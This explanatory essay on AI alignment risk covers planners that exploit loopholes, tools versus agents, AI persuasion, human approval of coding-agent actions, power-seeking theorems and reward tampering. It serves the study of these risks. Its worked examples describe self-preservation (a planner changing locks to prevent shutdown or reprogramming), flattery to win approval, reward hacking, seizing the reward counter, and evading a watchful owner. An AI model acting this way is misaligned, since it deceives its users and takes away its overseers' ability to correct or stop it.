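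Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If a plan scored highest, similar plans probably score well too, so when the designer blocks it, the next-best plan is often a close variant. In the article's example, an AI's objective is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine, and when they penalise every known drug, it plans to invent a new one. When they forbid it to administer any drug, it considers paying people to administer drugs, and then an advertising campaign for heroin. Each new rule seems to work until the AI becomes more capable and finds an option that the rule didn't cover.

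Arbital states three conditions for this to happen. The system must be searching for anything that meets its criterion, the domain must be too complicated for the designers to list every similar plan, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square works because programmers can check that no other square is equivalent to it. Chess is far more complicated, but its rules define winning exactly, so programmers don't have to keep adding bans on bad ways to win.

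Tax law meets these conditions, and people often respond to a new rule with a scheme that barely complies with it. Software has done something similar. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game. It found that damaged warships could instantly trade places with fuel tenders behind the lines, and the organisers changed the rules to stop this. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One let a player sink their own damaged ship so that it would not slow down the fleet.

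Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested the pattern on a larger scale. They rebuilt 32 real sets of rules, on matters such as air fares and drug patents, as they stood before regulators or companies closed certain loopholes. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write strategies that would score well under those rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated the consequences of each strategy. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

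On average, the model's strategies exploited 61% of the loopholes that people later closed in reality. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total number found. When the researchers continued five cases for 100 rounds instead of 10, the scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing, and later strategies often used the same underlying trick in more compliant language.

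Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the mechanism exists, and do not claim to have measured real-world damage. They simulated the consequences and used a language model to judge whether each strategy matched a historical loophole (it agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 cases). The trained model had probably read about some of the loopholes, so it may have recalled rather than invented them.

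Blocking routes can also work well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language-model agents cheat when they use software tools to carry out tasks. When the researchers closed gaps in the test environment, the rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. This conflicts less with the results of Liu and colleagues than it seems to, because a test environment has fewer gaps than a patent system and the researchers did not keep training the agents to get around each fix.

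Another remedy is for the system to learn the purpose behind the bans. The forum post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one, then a red one. The post suggests that the robot should infer from the list of bans that it should not break vases at all. A commenter adds that a child would understand this the first time. The post leaves open whether the method would work for less obvious values, and whether a system might instead learn to manipulate the people who issue the bans.

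A commenter on Arbital's page, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, agrees that the pattern would occur but doubts that it matters much. He thinks sensible developers will not build a system that maximises a formula with some exceptions added, because it so clearly would not work. Arbital's side replies that other designs will probably also end up choosing the highest-scoring option from a very large set. If they do, they will have the same problem even if nobody writes down a formula.

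### Failures that resist correction

A payroll program that crashes stops running. A plane crash or nuclear meltdown may do enormous harm, but Carlsmith points out that the harm remains passive. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up and may spread, but it doesn't respond to the clean-up crew's plans.

A planner whose model and search both work well can still fail if its objective is wrong, because it will competently pursue the wrong outcome. If its model includes the people in charge, it may also predict that they will intervene and that this would lower its score. Plans that keep them from noticing, or from acting in time, would then score higher than plans that don't. People would be facing an opponent that anticipates their next move, which Carlsmith sees as the difference between this risk and ordinary technological accidents.

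He considers computer viruses and disease-causing organisms a closer comparison than contamination, because they are adapted to copy themselves. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic, but only after the drug has killed the less resistant ones. A planner with a good enough model, however, could prepare for a countermeasure before anyone used it.

This contrast with ordinary software applies only to planners whose models include their own situation. A chess engine with its objective reversed would play skillfully to lose, but its owner could close the program. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems that do not seek power could still do a lot of harm. He argues that they could do only as much harm as their existing power allowed and would not resist being stopped, so people would have a much better chance of containing the problem.

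### A difference of degree?

Software much simpler than a planning agent also surprises its makers. An image classifier learns to recognise wolves without anyone writing the steps, and it may turn out to rely on the snow in the background. Large conventional programs fail in unexpected ways when parts written by different teams interact. Dharna and colleagues regard surprising behaviour as a general feature of complex learning systems.

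A training method called M-FOS produced agents that learned a form of extortion without an explicit model of their opponents. The agents played simple games in which two players meet repeatedly and can cooperate or betray each other. Game theorists had identified this form of extortion only about a decade earlier.

Surprise is therefore a poor way to tell planners from other software. A more useful test is how the software responds to an obstacle. If a person starts checking every picture that the classifier labels "wolf", the classifier carries on as before, because it neither predicts nor scores what the checker will do. The language model in the experiment by Liu and colleagues got around obstacles, but much of its search took place during training. When the researchers gave the same model the growing list of bans without training it further, it found 43% of the historical loopholes instead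 of 61%. A developer could end that part of the search by ending the training. A planner searches while it is running, so it can look for a way around a new obstacle as soon as the obstacle is in its model.

Even so, the boundary is vague, as Carlsmith admits. A route finder that could also book taxis would have a few more options, and one that could write to the host of the meeting would have many more. Neither change would make it the kind of system researchers fear, but each would add ways of meeting the objective that its designers had not considered, giving them more to check.

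## Does it matter whether the system recommends a plan or carries it out?

A recommender outputs a plan for people to carry out or reject, while a self-executing planner carries out the plan it selects. The workshop planner would be a recommender if it could only print its plan and the owner decided whether to buy the second machine. A recommender seems much safer, since its plan harms nobody until someone acts on it. How much safer depends on what the recommender predicts when it scores its advice and how well people can judge that advice.

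### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for recommenders in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. Karnofsky calls a recommender a "tool" and a self-executing planner an "agent". Both use their data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then takes that action, whereas the tool summarises its calculation for the user, including what the action would probably lead to along the way and which other actions would score well.

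Karnofsky's model for this is Google Maps. A driver who doesn't like the route it displays can change the settings or ignore it. The program may misinterpret a request and rank the wrong route first. But he sees no reason to expect it to trick the driver, because neither of its two steps is an instruction to maximise anything.

He also distinguished tools from "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. The discussions he had read described an oracle as either a dangerous agent kept confined or an agent with a carefully designed wish to be helpful. He argued that a tool would have no wishes.

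Karnofsky thought that people should expect advanced AI to take this form, because practically all software can run as a tool. Wherever the scoring is a separate step in the code, programmers can replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to display. He answered three objections:

- **A planner has to gather data, which is itself a way of acting.** He replied that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it can say so and suggest how to collect it. People could later stop reviewing some of these requests, once experience had shown that they were safe.
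- **Advanced AI will come from systems that improve themselves, and such systems will be agents.** He replied that people could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement, after which the process would stop and leave them with a better tool.
- **Someone will build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals.** He replied that anyone so reckless would hardly slow down to apply a theory of safe goals, so the remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

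### Plans that people cannot check

Yudkowsky replied the same year that calling the system a "tool" obscured most of the difficulty, though he didn't claim that an agent would be safer. A general version of Google Maps would need to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain the result. Nobody knew how to build any of these parts. An agent needs the first three as well, so he expected both projects to require much the same expertise.

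The system's explanation of a plan may also be too long for people to follow or too hard for them to check. A full explanation of why Deep Blue chose a pawn move would have been a tree of billions of move sequences. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but people may be unable to confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

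A designer could require plans that people understand, but the system would then have to optimise for some effect on its readers. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no treatment cost.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, argues in *Tools versus agents* that nearly all the difficulty lies in summarizing plans accurately for people. A catastrophic plan for ending human suffering would be listed as steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a politician and running a program, rather than as "kill all humans". Readers would therefore depend on the system's own account of where these steps lead. Training the system to write better summaries would require people to judge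 which summary of a plan is more accurate, and they cannot do that unless they already know what the plan would do. Armstrong concludes that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent.

One commenter objects that he assumes a system nobody can see into, when many planners have readable internal records and simpler AI systems could help people monitor more complex ones. The objection is strong for a route finder, since anyone can inspect its map and scores. It is much weaker for a large neural network, whose developers cannot simply read off what it predicts or why.

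People can also check some answers without understanding how the system found them. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number is hard, but anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the answer. A plan for reforming a tax system has no such simple check, and its flaws may only appear after people have carried it out. According to Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom acknowledges the advantage of checkable answers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But Bostrom also warns that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, or change the world to make it more predictable, and that people could misuse even a reliable one. He expects a tool with a powerful enough search to produce dangerous "creative" plans too.

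### Scoring the plan or scoring the message

Karnofsky's two steps don't specify which outcome the system predicts for action A. It could predict what would happen if people carried out A, or what will happen if it shows them A, which depends on whether they accept it. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* points out that if the parameter P depends on how people respond to the plan, the system starts to take the effects of presenting it into account.

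The workshop makes 160 units if the owner agrees to buy the second machine and 100 if he refuses. Suppose he agrees 60% of the time when the recommender describes the plan plainly, and 90% of the time when it flatters his judgement and plays down the difficulties.

A recommender that scores the plan gives it 160 however it words the description. A recommender that scores the message has to allow for refusal:

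- Plain description: 0.6 × 160 + 0.4 × 100 = 136
- Flattering description: 0.9 × 160 + 0.1 × 100 = 154

A message-scoring recommender therefore gains 18 units from flattery, while a plan-scoring recommender gains nothing. The message-scoring recommender doesn't need a goal of deceiving anyone, just as the original planner didn't need a goal of owning a second machine. It is in effect an agent whose actions are text, so Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to trick people doesn't apply to it.

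Taking the owner's response into account can also improve the advice. Leasing a machine would yield only 140 units, but if the owner would accept a plain proposal to lease 95% of the time, that proposal scores 138, slightly more than a plain proposal to buy. The recommender would then suggest a plan that he likes better. As the commenter notes, it also would not openly propose killing everyone, because people would refuse. However, a flattering proposal to buy still scores higher than either plain one.

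Flattery does the most harm when the recommender is wrong. Suppose the floor cannot bear the weight of a second machine, so buying one would stop production, but the recommender's model leaves out the floor. With the plain description, the owner refuses 40% of the time, which keeps the workshop running, and average output is 40 units. With the flattering description, average output is 10. Flattery therefore lowers average output by 30 units, although the recommender predicted a gain of 18.

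Scoring only the plan removes the incentive to flatter, but it doesn't make the plan good. If the score counts only units, the recommender isn't rewarded for mentioning that the new machine will keep the neighbours awake. The plan may also include manipulating other people, such as the supplier. Advice can have large effects simply because many people follow it. Gwern notes that route finders change traffic when many drivers take their suggestions, and that giving each driver the fastest route can make the roads slower for everyone.

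Keeping people's reactions out of the score is also hard. Armstrong imagines a plan that begins "First, kill Abdul. Then kill Beatrice." People would stop after the first few deaths, so a system that predicts this will rate the plan as ineffective. It will favour plans that people never want to stop, or don't want to stop until it is too late. A recommender could avoid this by assuming that people will carry out every step. But most real-world plans depend on how customers, colleagues and officials behave, which the recommender still has to predict. The designer would need the recommender to model people in general while ignoring how its own words affect the person reading them.

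A recommender can also come to favour persuasive messages without being programmed to. Developers who train it on user ratings, or on what happened after people read its advice, reward whatever wording got the advice accepted. In the workshop, training on recorded output would reinforce flattery, because output averages 154 units with flattering proposals and 136 with plain ones. The system could learn to flatter without ever predicting how the owner will react.

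### How persuasive AI already is

The acceptance rates in the workshop are invented, but there is good evidence that AI can change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again.

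The AI systems changed people's ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

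The researchers then coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and showing them what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers restricted it to the debaters' own message length and writing speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage probably comes from how much information it can deliver.

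This is a problem for anyone who relies on people to review a recommender's output. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also largely unable to tell when they were being misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. A long explanation full of specific facts may therefore make a reviewer more confident without improving the decision.

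The final experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In a follow-up with participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But fading matters less when someone is persuaded to approve a plan, because the approval may take only a moment and the plan may be hard to undo.

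These experiments did not test whether people would approve a flawed plan. The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas a plan-scoring recommender would have no such instruction. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, with no responsibility for the consequences of the policies they discussed. An engineer with time to investigate, or a second AI system that argues against the plan, might be much harder to persuade. The study therefore supports the claim that a message-scoring recommender would have an effective way to get its plans accepted more strongly than the claim that reviewers would usually fail to stop it.

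### The pressure to let the system act

Even a safe and useful recommender may lose out to systems that act. Gwern argues that agents will be both more economically competitive and more intelligent than tools.

His economic argument is that people are slow. Suppose a planner takes nine hours to produce a plan and a person takes one hour to review it. If the planner becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 hours, and the review is more than half of that. If it becomes a hundred times faster, a company that reviews each plan needs about 65 minutes per job, while a rival that skips the review needs about five. High-frequency trading is an extreme case, because no firm could compete if a person had to approve every trade.

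People also want results more than advice. Gwern gives the example of a traveller, who would rather skip the drive than get good directions for it. Yudkowsky made a related point against Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool. He argued that people overlook the programs that act without consulting them, such as those that reallocate a computer's memory or adjust a car's fuel mix.

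A person can become the weakest part of the system. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings.

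The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to do while it learns. It can pick the most informative data, run its own experiments and spend more time on harder questions. Researchers who examine a clinical trial's results as they arrive, for example, can often stop the trial after a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would need.

Gwern defines action broadly, including even a neural network's choice of which parts of an image to focus on. A recommender could make that choice too without affecting the outside world. It could also propose experiments for people to run, as Karnofsky suggested. But it couldn't act on the world directly and at machine speed, which is a real disadvantage in robotics or trading but a small one in a field where each experiment takes months anyway.

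Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can do as well as the tool where acting doesn't help and better where it does. He assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act, and that its horizon is long enough for exploration to pay off.

The proof works for an ideal planner, because adding options cannot lower the value of the best one. But real planners choose by estimated value, so an extra option can leave them worse off, as the chance to buy the worn-out machine did. Enough experience would correct such a mistake, as Gwern's first assumption requires, but planners face some decisions only once.

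The proof also measures performance by the system's own objective. If that objective leaves out something people care about, an agent that scores higher may serve them worse. And the proof compares an agent with a tool alone, whereas Karnofsky proposed a tool used by people who act on its advice. People with such a tool can do most of what an agent can, though more slowly, and they can reject its plans. Whether the agent does better in practice depends on how much the delay matters and how many bad plans the people would have stopped.

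### What people do when software asks for approval

Coding agents give some idea of how useful those refusals are. They are language-model agents, in which a large language model runs in a loop, uses tools and acts on its own outputs. They may not plan in the strict sense, but their users face the same choice between approving each action and letting the system proceed.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, at first asked for permission before every action that changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between messages from the user) compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets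 this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. But a user can only interrupt an action after it has started, which is too late if the action cannot be undone.

The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures are rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see everything its customers did with the results. They also come from late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a mistake.

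A bigger worry is that people pay little attention when they do give approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company tested what happens when one isn't. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

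A separate AI classifier that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells this product and benefits when its agents can work longer without stopping, so independent replication would be valuable. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Still, someone who has approved 50 harmless commands will plausibly barely read the next one.

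Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. They may reject a plan because it isn't what they had in mind, not because it is dangerous, so this doesn't show that they would catch a harmful plan. The gap does suggest that people engage more with a whole plan than with a long series of permission requests. With Karnofsky's tool, people would review whole plans, which they seem to take more seriously.

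AI systems are nevertheless increasingly used to carry out plans, most clearly in programming. Anthropic first offered the automated check in March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it available to all Claude Code users in July. In August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow. This resembles Karnofsky's proposal to remove human checks one at a time as each proved unnecessary. But a second AI system now does much of the checking, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

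## Why would a planning agent seek power?

A planning agent will seek power if its world model predicts that having power leads to outcomes it ranks higher. It doesn't have to value power for its own sake. The workshop planner, for example, acquired a second machine only to make more units. The same reasoning can lead a planner to protect itself from being switched off.

### The workshop and the off switch

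Suppose the owner may close the workshop for good at the end of day 5, and the planner estimates the probability of this as p. The planner spends the first two days acquiring the second machine, as before, and then makes 20 units a day. If the workshop stays open, the planner makes 160 units in ten days. If the owner closes it, the planner loses the last five days of production, or 100 units. If the planner does nothing about the risk, it therefore makes 160 − 100p units on average.

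The planner could also spend a day making sure that the owner cannot close the workshop, for example by having the locks changed. It would lose that day's output but be certain to produce 140 units, so this option scores higher whenever p is greater than 0.2.

If only the first five days count towards the objective, the closure comes too late to matter. Leaving the risk alone yields 60 units and preventing it yields 40, so the incentive disappears. With a longer horizon, the planner has a reason to prevent even small risks:

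| Days that count | Leave the risk alone | Prevent it | Prevention pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 40 | never |
| 7 | 100 − 40p | 80 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 160 − 100p | 140 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 560 − 500p | 540 | 0.04 |
| 105 | 2,060 − 2,000p | 2,040 | 0.01 |

The result also depends on the planner's model and search. If the model leaves out the owner's decision, the planner predicts 160 units if it carries on and 140 if it changes the locks, so it doesn't change them. If the search doesn't include changing the locks, the planner may predict the closure and do nothing about it. This is why Carlsmith's argument requires strategic awareness as well as planning.

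A modest objective doesn't always remove the incentive. Suppose the planner maximises the probability of meeting a quota. If the quota is 60 units, it will have met it by the end of day 5 and gains nothing by changing the locks. If the quota is 120, changing the locks raises its probability of success from 1 − p to 1. It will do so however small p is, because it can lose a day and still meet the quota.

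The owner might also reprogram the planner at the end of day 5 to keep the building quiet. The planner scores plans by units made and predicts that a silent workshop will make none, so it counts reprogramming as a loss of 100 units, the same as closure. This is the usual argument that agents will protect their goals from change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the general version in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing effective means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The workshop planner would still resist reprogramming, because it is designed to score every future by the number of units made.

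### From one objective to many

The calculation is the same whatever the units are, so the planner would change the locks to protect the production of chairs, vaccines or paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom claimed that some achievements would be useful for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Carlsmith frames the argument in terms of power, which he considers useful for achieving objectives almost by definition.

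In an often-cited example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware to do so.

Bostrom infers that agents will pursue certain things from the fact that those things would be useful to them. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this inference fails. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. Similarly, a second machine would be useful to the workshop planner with three days to work, but acquiring it would take too long.

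The same applies to the locks. Suppose the owner has a 50% chance of noticing the attempt and would close the workshop the same evening if he did. The planner does best to wait until day 5, when it has made 40 units. Its final total is then 40 units if the owner notices and 140 if he doesn't, an average of 90. Prevention is now worthwhile only if p is greater than 0.7, compared with 0.2 when the attempt was sure to succeed. Effective monitoring can therefore remove the incentive to resist without any change to the objective, but the incentive returns if the planner becomes better at avoiding notice.

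Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but asks how much power an agent would pursue and how much harm to others it would accept. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for existential risk has to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He calls this claim "catastrophic goal pursuit" and finds that neither the informal nor the mathematical arguments establish it.

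No such scruples limit the workshop planner, because its objective counts only units. Whether real systems would resemble it or Thorstad depends on the objectives they end up with. The usual argument is that they could end up with dangerous ones because their rewards are badly specified or their goals carry over badly to new situations. In one experiment, for example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

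Thorstad replies that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that language models understand a good deal about human morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every human tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence about what a planner would do, since a planner can identify people's objections to a plan even if its objective gives them no weight.

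### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The workshop example has one environment and one objective. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove which actions are optimal for most objectives, represented as reward functions. They consider Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, where each state has a reward and the agent knows which state it is in. They assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats.

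"Most" here means most of the ways to reassign a reward function's numbers among the states, whichever reward function you start with. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three states (off, in the workshop or in the garden) and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these numbers. "Off" receives the 3 in two of them, so the best policy avoids being off in the other four. If there were 99 alternatives to being off, "off" would be the best state in only 1% of the assignments. The exact rewards don't matter, as long as one is higher than all the others.

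Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, and γ is the discount factor. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. E is the average over the possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

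For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that is off stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward of that state, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states chooses the one with the higher reward, so its power is the average of the larger of the two rewards, 2/3.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" has two main results. The first applies when two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, with the states relabelled. Whatever the discount factor, the action that leads to the larger part is then optimal for at least as many ways of assigning rewards to states as the other action. The second result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. If such an agent could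 settle in any of several states, then for any one of them, it tends to settle in another. Being switched off is one such state, because the agent can never leave it, so the best policy under most reward assignments is to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, these agents tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

The theory does not make power-seeking optimal by definition. In a small environment from the paper, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. For the random rewards described above, the first action is optimal only a third of the time.

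Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Real-world agents usually see only part of their environment, and learned policies are rarely optimal. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how human override affects an agent's calculations, later work extended the results to a broader class of decision-makers and to agents that learn a goal in training. These extensions still describe tendencies across many goals, so they cannot predict what a particular agent will do.

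### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad makes three objections. First, he argues that the theorems concern whether an agent would avoid shutdown, but the risk argument also requires a reason for the agent to disempower humanity. Even an agent whose goal is to save the whales may want to avoid shutdown. The theorems measure power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent gaining this ability doesn't imply that people lose it.

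Second, he shows that the count depends on how one describes the environment. He replaces the single off state with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. This would be an easy way to make agents harmless, unless a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as equivalent to being off. But that would mean giving up the assumption that more states mean more options worth having. In the earlier example, splitting "off" into 100 states with slightly different dreams would make some form of "off" the best choice for nearly all assignments of 102 different rewards.

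Third, a statement about most reward functions doesn't tell us how an agent with a particular one will behave. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. Swapping these two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean it's luck that he isn't one. Training also pushes an agent towards some reward functions and away from others. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point, acknowledging that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

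These objections are strong against deriving a probability of catastrophe from the theorems. They are much weaker against the workshop argument, which doesn't depend on counting reward functions. A planner that maximises output over ten days will change the locks if p is high enough, even if leaving them alone would be better for every other possible objective. The theorems can make it less surprising that this happens for many objectives, but predicting the behaviour of a real system requires knowing something about its objective and its options.

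Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance. In a one-off decision between two options, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, an AI calculating the digits of π could continue, or it could pause to use humanity's atoms for something else. If we know nothing about its desires, including whether it minds the interruption, the two choices are equally likely.

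Gallow finds that when an agent has more than two options, there is a bias towards those that leave less to chance. He doubts that this favours the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, and a disruptive agent may leave more to chance if it keeps operating than if it is shut down. He does find a bias towards an agent preserving its desires and, when it makes decisions in sequence, a bias towards acts that leave more choices open later. But he doesn't equate more choices with more power in the ordinary sense. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

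Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### When an agent would take the risk

Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He describes an agent's position by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it. He says this covers survival, because an agent that keeps running can usually still do nothing, so it loses no options by surviving.

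Few real choices are this simple, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, the two positions are:

- **The power to avoid.** The agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
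- **The power to promote.** The agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster will choose the power to avoid, which lets it rule out the disaster. The power to promote would still leave a 1/6 chance of disaster. An agent that wants only one particular outcome will choose the power to promote, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Which position is more attractive therefore depends on the agent's goals.

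These difficulties largely disappear if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would want such power, unless it already expects to do very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney contrasts this with a world much like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for absolute power and pursuing it is very risky. In that world, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AI systems would do.

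The argument is therefore strongest for a planner far more capable than the people and other AI systems around it. In the workshop example with a watchful owner, such a planner might reduce the chance that the owner notices from 50% to 1%. The threshold for changing the locks would then fall from 0.7 to 0.21, close to its value when the attempt was sure to succeed.

An agent can gain power without disempowering anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an AI might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction. They compare it to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy all its competitors, because it cares at least a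 little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

### Taking control of the reward

So far the planner's objective has been in place from the start. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose a counter by the workshop door registers each finished unit and sends the planner a reward. The owner means this to teach the planner to make units. Applied to the workshop, their argument has six premises:

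1. **The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person would.** It will therefore consider that the reward depends on units and also that it depends on the counter.
2. **It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.** If it would gain by finding out which hypothesis is right, it will try to find out.
3. **It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis that the owner intended.** Every past unit went through the counter, so the data fit both hypotheses equally well.
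4. **A test is cheap.** The planner can press the counter by hand once and see whether a reward arrives. It does arrive, because the counter is what sends it.
5. **An agent with enough options can probably find a way to take control of the reward.** In the workshop this is easy, but people would guard a real system's reward more carefully.
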